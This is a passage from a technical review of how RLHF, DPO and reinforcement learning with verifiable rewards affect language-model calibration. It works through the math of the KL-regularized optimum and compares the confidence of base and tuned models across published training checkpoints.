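The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between p and p*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore p = p*, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

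Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and the first answer has a reward of 1 while the other two have a reward of 0.

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |

If β is 0.1, a preference for the first answer that only 73% of raters share is enough to turn an even chance of giving that answer into near-certainty, whether or not the answer is true.

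With a smaller β, even slight preferences have the same effect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) gives 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that setting, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,026. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward answers among those the reference model could produce, according to the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

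The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, which training may not reach in practice. PPO, the usual algorithm, only approximates this optimum, and developers can stop training early. A model that gets partway there shifts in the same direction, but by less.

### When a reward counts as evidence

Confidence should rise during preference tuning if the reward carries information about which answer is right. Under Bayes' rule, the correct new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the probability of seeing the evidence if that answer is right. The optimum of RLHF has the same form, with e^(r/β) in place of that second factor. If the reference model is calibrated, the tuned model will be too when e^(r/β) matches the strength of the evidence. Otherwise, the tuned model will be calibrated only if errors in opposite directions happen to cancel.

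In the example, suppose the first answer's lead in reward is 2.7 times as likely when that answer is right as when one of the others is. The correct updated confidence is 0.73, which β = 1 produces. With β = 0.1, the tuned model's confidence is what it would be if the lead were 22,026 times as likely when the first answer is right. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the original and favoring the same answer, would justify that confidence, but the reward supplied only one.

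Suppose the raters preferred the first answer only because it was longer. On 1,000 questions of this kind, a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.5 is right on 500. Tuning with β = 0.1 raises its confidence to 0.99995, but it is still right on 500. A larger β makes this unwarranted increase in confidence smaller, but no choice of β eliminates it.

This analysis suggests why a single temperature could repair most of the miscalibration in the early experiment by Kadavath and colleagues. Suppose raters tend to prefer what the model already considered likely, so that r(y) = k ln p₀(y) for some positive k. The tuned probability is then proportional to p₀(y) raised to the power 1 + k/β. This tuning sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, and a temperature of 1 + k/β restores the original probabilities exactly. The temperature of 2.5 in the experiment would correspond to k/β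 = 1.5. A reward for length or tone does not depend on p₀(y) in this way. It raises some wrong answers above right ones, and changing the temperature cannot restore their original order.

A reward for an assertive tone may also affect the three readings of confidence differently. If a model words every possible value in two ways, such as "It is 37" and "I think it is 37", in equal proportions, a preference for the first wording multiplies the total probability of every value by the same factor, so agreement confidence does not change. But a model may hedge mostly on unlikely values. In an extreme case, it always asserts a value with probability 0.6 and always hedges one with probability 0.4. A reward lead of 1 for assertion, with β = 0.5, then raises the first value's probability to 0.92, even though the reward depends only on tone.

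Stated confidence is more exposed, because it is part of the text that raters see. Suppose that before tuning a model writes "95%" with probability 0.3 and "60%" otherwise, and that "95%" earns 0.5 more reward. After tuning at β = 0.1, the model will write "95%" in 98.5% of its answers. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes more generally that neither RLHF nor DPO contains a proper scoring rule for stated confidence. Where raters favour higher figures, the best policy is to overstate confidence, and no other term of the objective corrects the figure towards the truth. The KL penalty limits how far the model may move from its original behaviour, but does not measure whether its figures are accurate. This argument assumes that raters, or the reward model, favour confident figures, which needs separate evidence.

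### DPO and the claim of endless growth

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the equation r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula. Since Z is the same for both answers to a question, it cancels. The chance that a rater prefers answer w to answer l becomes σ(βm), where m is the margin:

m = ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))

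The margin measures how much tuning has increased the odds of w against l. It is 0 before training, and a margin of 2 means that the odds have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. For a pair in which the rater chose w, the loss is −ln σ(βm). The slope of ln σ(u) is σ(−u), so the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

−β σ(−βm) × [gradient of ln p(w) − gradient of ln p(l)]

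Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−βm) scales the step. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 when βm reaches 3 and 0.007 when βm reaches 5, but it never reaches zero.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that DPO drives the margin towards infinity, and the model's confidence in facts it does not know rises with it. The claim about the margin holds when each pair has one fixed label, because the loss then always falls as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. But the margin grows very slowly. If it were free to move by itself, βm would increase roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so each further increase of 1 would require 2.7 times as much total training. In the paper's own run of ten passes over the data, the gap between the raw scores of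 the top two tokens rose from 3.61 to 4.51.

The result changes if raters disagree. Suppose 70% of them prefer w and 30% prefer l. The average loss is

−0.7 ln σ(βm) − 0.3 ln σ(−βm)

and its slope with respect to βm is σ(βm) − 0.7. It is zero when σ(βm) = 0.7, which gives βm = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Beyond that point, the raters who chose l pull the margin back harder than the others push it forward.

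A finite margin can still be large. With β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 8.5, which multiplies the odds of w by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. Two answers that started out equally likely end at 99.98% and 0.02%. With β = 0.5 the split is 84 to 16, and it matches the raters' 70 to 30 only when β = 1. For users who rely on the model's confidence, the value of β may matter more than whether the margin has a limit.

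Because the DPO loss is a logarithmic score, σ(βm) = 0.7 is a calibrated forecast of a rater's choice. *Know When You're Wrong* similarly describes DPO as fitting the probabilities of preferences instead of outputs. A well-fitted DPO model can therefore predict accurately how often people will prefer an answer while being badly overconfident in the answer itself.

Real preference data lie between the two cases. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous when a pair has only a few labels. With three independent labels, all three favour the more popular answer 51% of the time, and with one label the result is always unanimous. If one answer always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal probability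 of the loser is then zero for every β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the model.

They add that RLHF may be less vulnerable in practice. Its separate reward model must give finite rewards, and developers often restrain that model's training, so it tends to understate one-sided preferences. DPO has no separate reward model and loses that protection. But a network does not store a separate margin for each pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs act on the same weights, somewhat as disagreement over a single pair would. Margins can therefore grow without limit only if the model memorizes individual pairs, which becomes more likely as developers repeat the same data.

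#### From one pair to other questions

The second half of the conclusion, that confidence grows with the margin, also assumes that training makes the preferred answer more likely. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.00005. The odds in favour of the preferred answer have grown a hundredfold, but it is now half as likely as before. The lost probability has gone to answers that no rater compared. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this effect, called likelihood displacement, among the known failures of preference learning and traces it to the DPO gradient.

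Huang and colleagues assume that a model without the relevant knowledge will lower its loss by scaling up its final scores, which widens the top token's lead at every position. This is plausible, since scaling is a simple change that would lower the loss on many preference pairs at once. But the loss function alone doesn't imply it, and a model could also lower its loss by learning which style raters like.

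The gap is widest for questions outside the preference data. If the data contain stories and summaries, no term in the loss involves the load on a beam. The model's confidence in such a figure changes only because the same weights produce both kinds of text, so whether it rises, and by how much, has to be measured. RLHF has the same limitation, because its formula holds for each question on which the reward acts but does not determine what the tuned network will do on other questions.

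### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for tuning that nearly eliminates an answer favoured by a minority. Its simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so the model gets the highest average reward by giving that answer every time.

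The KL penalty prevents this extreme but introduces a bias of its own. With β = 1, the optimum can be written as a rule about odds:

tuned odds = reference odds × preference odds

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers, and the reference model already gives that answer 80% of the time. Tuning multiplies the reference odds of 4 to 1 by the raters' odds of 7 to 3, which makes them about 9.3 to 1, so the tuned model gives the first answer 90% of the time. If the reference model gives an answer 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the other, the tuned model still gives the unpopular answer 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even with a perfect reward model. They also found that the odds between two sampled answers are often this lopsided in real reference models, possibly because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

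Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the tuned probabilities match the raters' preferences. This is sensible for matters of taste, such as choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy one, where the reference model's influence is a bias. It would be a mistake for exact questions, because if 70% of raters prefer a wrong figure, the matched model gives that figure 70% of the time. The reference model's odds may be the best evidence available on such questions, and if they reflect real knowledge, Bayes' rule requires multiplying by them.

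*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to calibration. It argues that a model which has learned to favour one answer in each training pair more strongly than people do will do the same with new choices. Given a question with options A to D, the model would put nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. This would explain why tuned models are overconfident on multiple-choice tests. It remains a hypothesis about generalization, because the preference-tuning objective does not require a model trained on pairs of long answers to behave the same way when choosing between single letters.

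### A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong

Replacing the raters with an automatic check removes rewards that have nothing to do with truth, but the pressure towards certainty remains. A model may be unable to tell some questions apart, such as questions about the birth years of people it knows almost nothing about. If it has three candidate answers, it has to give them the same probabilities for every question in that group. The first candidate might be right for 50% of the questions, the second for 30% and the third for 20%.

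A calibrated model samples the candidates in these proportions. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always gives the first candidate earns 0.5. In general, the average reward is

Σ p(y) q(y)

where q(y) is the share of questions for which answer y is right. This is a weighted average of the q values, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest. The best model under this objective has a token and agreement confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 50%.

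The average reward is the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. As a scoring rule, this is the linear score, which is improper. Next-token training instead averages the logarithm of that probability, which heavily penalizes false certainty.

A KL penalty again softens the result. If the reference model is calibrated on these questions, tuning multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(q/β) and renormalizes. With β = 0.1 the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and with β = 0.01 it exceeds 0.999999. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and describes the KL term as only opposing that pressure. *Know When You're Wrong* likewise argues that reinforcement learning sharpens probabilities until even small advantages lead to near-certainty. That is true of the reward term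 alone, but a KL penalty stops the sharpening at a definite point that depends on β.

The pressure is weaker among correct responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) presents a proof that training without a penalty ends with all probability on a single correct response. But the same proof shows that any distribution over the correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective permits this collapse without requiring it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a penalty, equally rewarded responses keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. If "7" was 60 times as likely as "$7.00", it remains so. How probability is divided among correct responses affects the token confidence of a particular wording, but not the agreement confidence.

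Rewarding a model without an answer key is more dangerous. Some training methods give a reward of 1 to whichever answer the model produces most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that such training drives the probability of that answer to 1, even when it is wrong. Agreement confidence is then 100% on every question and can no longer help find errors.

Rewards based on real checks can also damage discrimination. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) examines GRPO, an algorithm common in RLVR that compares each sampled answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. According to its proof, improving this objective does not guarantee that confidence will better rank right answers above wrong ones. In its experiments, the ranking got worse as accuracy rose. Rescaling the confidence afterwards cannot repair the ranking.

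This pressure does not apply to stated confidence, because a reward for correctness alone is the same whether the model writes "60%" or "99%" after its answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that such a reward therefore favours neither overstatement nor understatement. The reward also does nothing to keep stated confidence in line with the model's accuracy as that accuracy changes during training.

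## Comparing models before and after each training stage

Researchers have measured how much training changes a model's confidence by testing models on the same questions at different points in their training. Some compare a base model with the finished chat model made from it. A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages. Comparing consecutive checkpoints shows the effect of a single stage.

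### Base models and finished models

The largest comparison comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The evaluations used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, contains questions selected because they were hard for OpenAI's models.

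The researchers measured agreement confidence by showing each model five worked examples and then having it answer every question 50 times. For the factual questions, a second language model grouped answers with the same meaning. They then checked whether the answer in the largest group was correct.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Many of the finished models were overconfident. (When the models wrote out their reasoning in mathematics, base models were miscalibrated too.)

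The difficulty of the questions limits how overconfident a model can look. A model that gives the same answer all 50 times has a confidence of 100%, so its calibration error equals its error rate, which is 0.1 if it gets 90% of the questions right and 0.7 if it gets 30% right. Nakkiran and colleagues found little other relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models. A large calibration error on a hard question set may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the training.

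Fifty samples are also too few to examine confidence near certainty. A model that gives its most common answer 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of giving it in all 50 samples, and would then look the same as a model that always gives that answer. The results show that base models are well calibrated over most of the scale, but not whether a base model's 99% differs from its 99.9%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, so most of the miscalibration in this family appeared with preference tuning. The comparison covers only one family of models and one set of training data, and other families give different results.

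### How much the chat template adds

A finished chat model normally receives each question inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A base model receives plain text, so the usual comparison between them changes both the model and the prompt format.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of training from the effect of the chat template. They tested six pairs of base and finished models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability each model gave to each option letter. The finished models answered the questions twice, once in the plain format used for the base models and once with the chat template.

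| Model | ECE, base | ECE, finished, plain text | ECE, finished, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
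| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and by 1.1 with the template. The Brier score got worse at both steps, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

The average increase is 13.1 points, but Gemma 3 4B accounts for about two fifths of the total, and the median is just under 10 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, post-training added only 2.2 points, less than the 2.9 the template added.

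With the template, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.421 and an error rate of 41.9%. The two figures would be this close if the model put nearly all its probability on one letter every time, much like the imaginary model C, which reported 0.99 on every question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they calculated ECE over all four options of each question, but such a model would then have an ECE of only about 0.21. The published figures therefore seem to cover only the option the model chose.

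Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with factual questions that the models answered in their own words. They counted confident errors, which they define as wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Base | Finished, plain text | Finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

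Removing the template eliminates 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, which doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of it. The base models' prompt also included two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only a name, while the finished models' plain prompt had neither. Without them, a model may write a longer answer, which changes its average token probability.

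The test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues is cleaner, because both models received the same plain prompt. It suggests that the template usually matters much less than post-training. But it only covers the choice between four letters, and the template may matter more when a model has to produce a name or a figure.

### Confident errors in the Tulu 3 models

Tulu 3 is a series of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama-3.1-8B. The institute published a checkpoint after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR), so researchers can follow one model through all three. Huang and colleagues tested the base model and the three checkpoints on 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people, places and works. Each model gave its most probable answer, and a program compared it with a list of accepted names.

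The first two columns of figures below come from the paper and are percentages of all questions. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the confident errors divided by all the confident answers.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
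| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

The number of confident errors grew from 63 to 852, which Huang and colleagues describe as a 13.7-fold increase, using rounded percentages. This was partly because the later models gave many more confident answers overall. The base model passed the confidence threshold on 7% of the questions and the final model on 28%. The error rate among those answers roughly tripled.

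Which figure matters depends on how people use the model. If a company runs all 22,267 questions through it and accepts every answer above 0.95, it will accept 852 errors from the final model, compared with 63 from the base model. It will also accept nearly four times as many right answers from the final model. The error rate is a better guide for someone deciding whether to trust one confident answer. Out of 1,000 such answers, about 41 would be wrong with the base model and 135 with the final one.

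The answers that each stage added to the confident group were also less reliable than those already in it. SFT added 7.6 percentage points of confident answers, of which 12% were wrong. For the answers added by DPO, the figure was 17%, and for those added by RLVR it was 24%. (These are net figures, since some answers may also have dropped out of the group.)

#### What the 0.95 threshold measures

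The probability a model gives a whole answer can be lower than the answer's average token probability. If each token in a three-token answer has a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.86. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore be wrong on more than 5% of the answers above the 0.95 threshold. The table shows that confident answers became less reliable from stage to stage, but it doesn't show exactly how overconfident any of the models was.

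Answers also became slightly longer, from an average of about 2.5 tokens for the base model to a little over 3 for the later checkpoints. Huang and colleagues assume that the first token largely determines which name the model gives, and that the remaining tokens are almost certain. If so, the base model's answers needed a first-token probability of about 0.88 to pass the threshold, while the later checkpoints' answers needed about 0.85. This makes the later checkpoints look somewhat more confident, but the difference is probably too small to explain a threefold rise in the error rate.

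They also report the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability and does not depend on answer length. It fell at each stage, from 3.63 in the base model to 2.82 after SFT, 2.15 after DPO and 1.94 after RLVR. An entropy of 3.63 corresponds to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 to one among about 7. But some of the base model's spread may have come from different ways of starting the same answer, and losing that part would not increase the model's confidence in the answer itself.

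#### Conflicting tables

Huang and colleagues' results for the base model Llama-3.1-8B vary from table to table, although the questions are supposed to be the same. The number of confident errors is 38 in one table, 23 in another and 63 in the table with the Tulu 3 results. In one table, the base model's accuracy is 55.3% for both question sets together, and Meta's post-training lowers it. In another, its accuracy is 32.1% on one set and 48.6% on the other, or about 39% overall, and post-training raises accuracy on both sets.

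These differences affect the error rate too. In the first table, Meta's post-training raised the error rate among confident answers from 2.6% to 10.7%, a factor of four. In the second, it rose from 0.3% to 6.1%, a factor of 18. Both tables show that confident answers became less reliable, but the size of the change is uncertain. The Tulu 3 figures come from a single table, whose base model results are close to those in the first table, so the order of the checkpoints is easier to trust than the exact percentages.

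The first table covers five pairs of base and finished models. Huang and colleagues emphasize the number of confident errors, which grew by a factor of 10 to 35. The error rate among confident answers (those above the threshold) grew less, but still by a factor of 3 to 10, from 2.6–3.9% in the base models to 10.5–25.6% in the finished ones. The finished Qwen3-8B had the highest rate.

#### The Zephyr models

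Huang and colleagues also tracked Mistral-7B through the SFT and DPO stages that produced the chat model Zephyr. The model made 186 confident errors before SFT, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. Comparing only the last two counts makes it look as if preference tuning increased confident errors fiftyfold.

Most of this change comes from the length of the answers. The base model answered in about 3 tokens, the SFT version in about 10 to 12, and Zephyr in 29 to 41. A sentence can be worded in many ways, so the SFT version's average token probability rarely reached the 0.95 threshold, even when the tokens stating the fact had high probability. Only about 93 of its answers passed, and 13 of these (14%) were wrong. After DPO, far more answers passed, and 17% of them were wrong. With so few SFT answers above the threshold, the difference in error rates could easily be chance.

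When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the apparent improvement after SFT disappeared, with the SFT version making 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. In answers as long as Zephyr's, the average depends mostly on how predictable the wording is and very little on the tokens that state the fact. Looking only at the first token doesn't solve this problem, because a full sentence often starts with a word such as "The". The Zephyr figures are therefore weak evidence of how DPO affects confidence in facts. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the same kind of models and avoided the problem by grouping answers by meaning.

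### Whether agreement still reveals errors

If a tuned model's token confidence is too high, a user might instead ask the question several times and see whether the answers agree. One measure of agreement, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. Huang and colleagues report that its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned models, which is barely better than chance. If this held for all questions, post-training would have destroyed the information that agreement gives about whether an answer is right, and no recalibration could restore it.

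But the figure probably doesn't cover all questions. It appears in the description of an experiment that repeatedly sampled answers to questions the models had got confidently wrong. The detailed results for agreement are similar, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, and cover only answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Agreement is unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones in this group, because a model will usually repeat an answer to which it gives such a high probability, whether or not it is correct. An AUROC for all questions would also include wrong answers that vary between samples, which are easier to detect.

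Huang and colleagues don't specify which answers the 0.78 for base models covers. If it includes doubtful answers and the 0.51 does not, part of the drop comes from comparing different groups of answers. The figures do show that repeated sampling is a poor way to find errors among a tuned model's most confident answers.

Token confidence did somewhat better on the same answers, with an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral and 0.72 for Qwen. Small differences in token confidence above 0.95 therefore still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In this respect, these models are less like model C, although at an AUROC of 0.66 many wrong answers still rank above right ones.

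### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

Studies that follow a model through its training have disagreed since 2023 about how much SFT harms calibration. In the Tulu 3 models, the error rate among confident answers rose as much during SFT as during DPO, but SFT did little harm in the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

Zhu and colleagues trained the models themselves, starting from LLaMA-7B. They used two sets of example answers, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model had generated one set, Alpaca, from 175 human-written tasks, and volunteers had written the other, OpenAssistant. They tested calibration on ordinary next-token prediction, names in Wikipedia text and MMLU.

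Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because its examples resemble one another. The OpenAssistant model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model after one pass through the data, but got worse with further passes, which is consistent with overfitting. Zhu and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, calibration hardly changed from one pass to the next.

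The study then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca and found no significant further harm to calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because the study used LoRA for this stage and had already found that LoRA limits changes in calibration. The SFT model it started from was trained without LoRA and was already poorly calibrated. A fair comparison would have used the same training method for both stages.

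#### Uncertainty about the format and about the answer

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, offer an explanation that may account for part of the disagreement. When a model faces a multiple-choice question, it may be unsure which option is right, and also unsure whether to begin its reply with a letter at all. It could start with "Let's think step by step" instead. The probability of a letter is the product of the two:

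p(letter) = p(starting with a letter) × p(this letter, if it starts with one)

Suppose a base model starts its reply to a multiple-choice question with an answer letter 30% of the time, and when it does, it chooses B 80% of the time. The probability of B is then 0.24, which makes the model look very underconfident. If five worked examples in the prompt show that the reply should be a letter, the probability of starting with a letter rises to nearly 1 and the probability of B rises to about 0.8, even though the model is no surer of the answer.

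He et al. found that Llama base models were underconfident without examples in the prompt and well calibrated with them, while the tuned models were overconfident in both cases. One of the tuned models, Vicuna, was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations with ChatGPT, without any preference tuning. SFT alone can therefore be enough to make a model overconfident.

They also followed two models through their training. In the one that started from Llama-1 7B, confidence on MMLU rose during SFT and again during RLHF. In the one that started from Mistral 7B, confidence stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral was the only tuned model in their study that kept its base model's calibration.

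To find out why, He and colleagues trained Llama-1 7B on a very simple task, in which the model had to pick the option containing a given word. They tried SFT and DPO, and for each they made three versions:

- The format version taught the model only to begin with a letter. In DPO, for example, it learned to prefer "(A)" to "It's (A)".
- The choice version taught it only which letter to pick.
- The mixed version taught it both.

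They then tested the models on MMLU, which is unrelated to finding words. The format versions had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with worked examples. The choice and mixed versions were overconfident, and the choice version of DPO was the worst.

In the word task, the right option is easy to see, so a model can be nearly certain and still be calibrated. The models apparently carried this certainty over to questions they answered less reliably. This happened with both SFT and DPO, which suggests that the content of the training examples matters as well as the objective. SFT on general conversation may mostly teach a model how to reply, while SFT on examples with many definite-answer questions may also teach it to be certain.

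This could help explain why SFT had different effects on Mistral and Tulu 3. Mistral's SFT data consisted of general conversations, while Tulu 3's 940,000 examples included many mathematics problems and other questions with definite answers. This explanation is a guess, because no one has trained both base models on both sets of data. It also doesn't explain why Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant.

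#### Differences in measurement

The studies also measured confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, so a model does not appear more confident just because it settles on one wording. Huang and colleagues used the probability of one particular wording, which rises when SFT teaches a model to answer in a consistent style.

This may account for part of the increase during SFT in the Tulu 3 models. If a base model spreads probability across several wordings, only its most confident answers will reach an average token probability of 0.95. Once SFT has removed that uncertainty about wording, less confident answers will also pass the threshold, and the error rate above it could rise even if the model's confidence in each fact stayed the same. The two worked examples in the base model's prompt should have reduced this effect but may not have removed it.

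*Know When You're Wrong* reports the most favourable result for SFT. Its experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data. On average over seven tasks, SFT reduced the ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of objective matters, because the starting model and the data were the same. It is weaker evidence about SFT as developers normally use it, which is straight after pre-training and for questions of every kind. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it had overconfidence to correct. The training data also came from the same seven tasks as the test and included questions about whether the model's own answers were right.

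The next table lists the studies that followed a model from its base version through SFT to preference tuning. It leaves out Zephyr's confident errors because of the problem with answer length.

| Study | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Calibration worse, especially with Alpaca | RLHF: no significant change |
| He and colleagues | Llama-1 7B | Confidence higher | RLHF: higher again |
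| He and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Confidence unchanged | DPO: much higher |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Little harm to calibration | DPO: clearly miscalibrated |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Error rate among confident answers rises from 4.1% to 8.0% | DPO: rises to 11.6% |

The two studies of Mistral agree, although one measured token confidence on multiple-choice questions and the other measured agreement on open questions. But they tested closely related models, so their results are not independent. The two studies of the first LLaMA model disagree about RLHF, and one possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues used LoRA.

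### The share due to preference tuning

In the most direct test of preference tuning alone, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct by DPO on 3,000 preference pairs. After one pass through the data, its ECE had risen from 0.357 to 0.378, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 47.1%. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,641, but a second set of results for the same settings gives 1,630, so the change is not much larger than the variation between runs.

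The effect depended on β, the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its starting point. With a looser β of 0.05, the ECE rose to 0.389 and confident errors rose to 1,701. With a tighter β of 0.2, the ECE rose only to 0.370, and confident errors fell slightly, to 1,595. The theory predicts this order.

They also repeated the run with preference pairs from Anthropic's collection of conversations between people and an assistant. Confident errors rose to 1,718, the most of any one-pass run, but the ECE rose only to 0.362. Judgements about which conversation is better can therefore affect a model's confidence in facts the judges were not assessing.

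In all these runs, the ECE rose by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Commercial preference tuning uses far more data, so its effect could be larger. When Huang and colleagues repeated the same 3,000 pairs for eight passes, confident errors reached 2,409. Mistral-7B-Instruct was already very overconfident at the start, so it had less room to get worse than a well-calibrated model would.

The Tulu 3 models give the best available estimate of how much each training stage harms calibration. The error rate among confident answers rose by 9.3 percentage points in total. SFT accounts for 3.9 of these points, DPO for 3.5 and RLVR for 1.9, so preference tuning (DPO) accounts for a little under two fifths of the increase. If part of the rise during SFT came only from more consistent wording, preference tuning's share of the real loss of calibration would be larger. Preference tuning accounted for most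 of the harm in the Mistral models and almost none in the LLaMA model of Zhu and colleagues.

The evidence suggests that preference tuning usually makes a model more overconfident, but it does not show that preference tuning is the only cause or always the main one. RLVR also made confident answers less reliable, even though it uses no preference judgements.

Preference tuning does not always lead to severe miscalibration. Xiao, Hou and colleagues, who proposed preference collapse as an explanation for overconfidence, note that Meta's own post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated. Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues partly support this. In plain text, that model's ECE after post-training was 0.118, nearly twice that of its base model but less than a third of the 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. Meta's post-training included DPO, so how a developer carries out post-training seems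 to matter at least as much as whether it includes preference tuning.

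## Reward models, benchmark grading and stated confidence

In theory, preference tuning inflates stated confidence if raters, or a reward model trained on their choices, favour answers that sound sure. Researchers have looked for this preference in human comparisons and in reward model scores. They have also studied whether the usual benchmarks encourage guessing, and how well the tuned models report their confidence.

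### How raters treat hedged answers

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) examined expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", in datasets of human comparisons used for preference tuning. Raters chose texts with expressions of doubt 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty, and 9% less often than plain statements. They did not favour expressions of certainty over plain statements, so a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out expressions of doubt.

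The texts differed in more than tone, so the raters may have marked down some of those that expressed doubt because their answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues put MMLU questions to nine chat models, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty.

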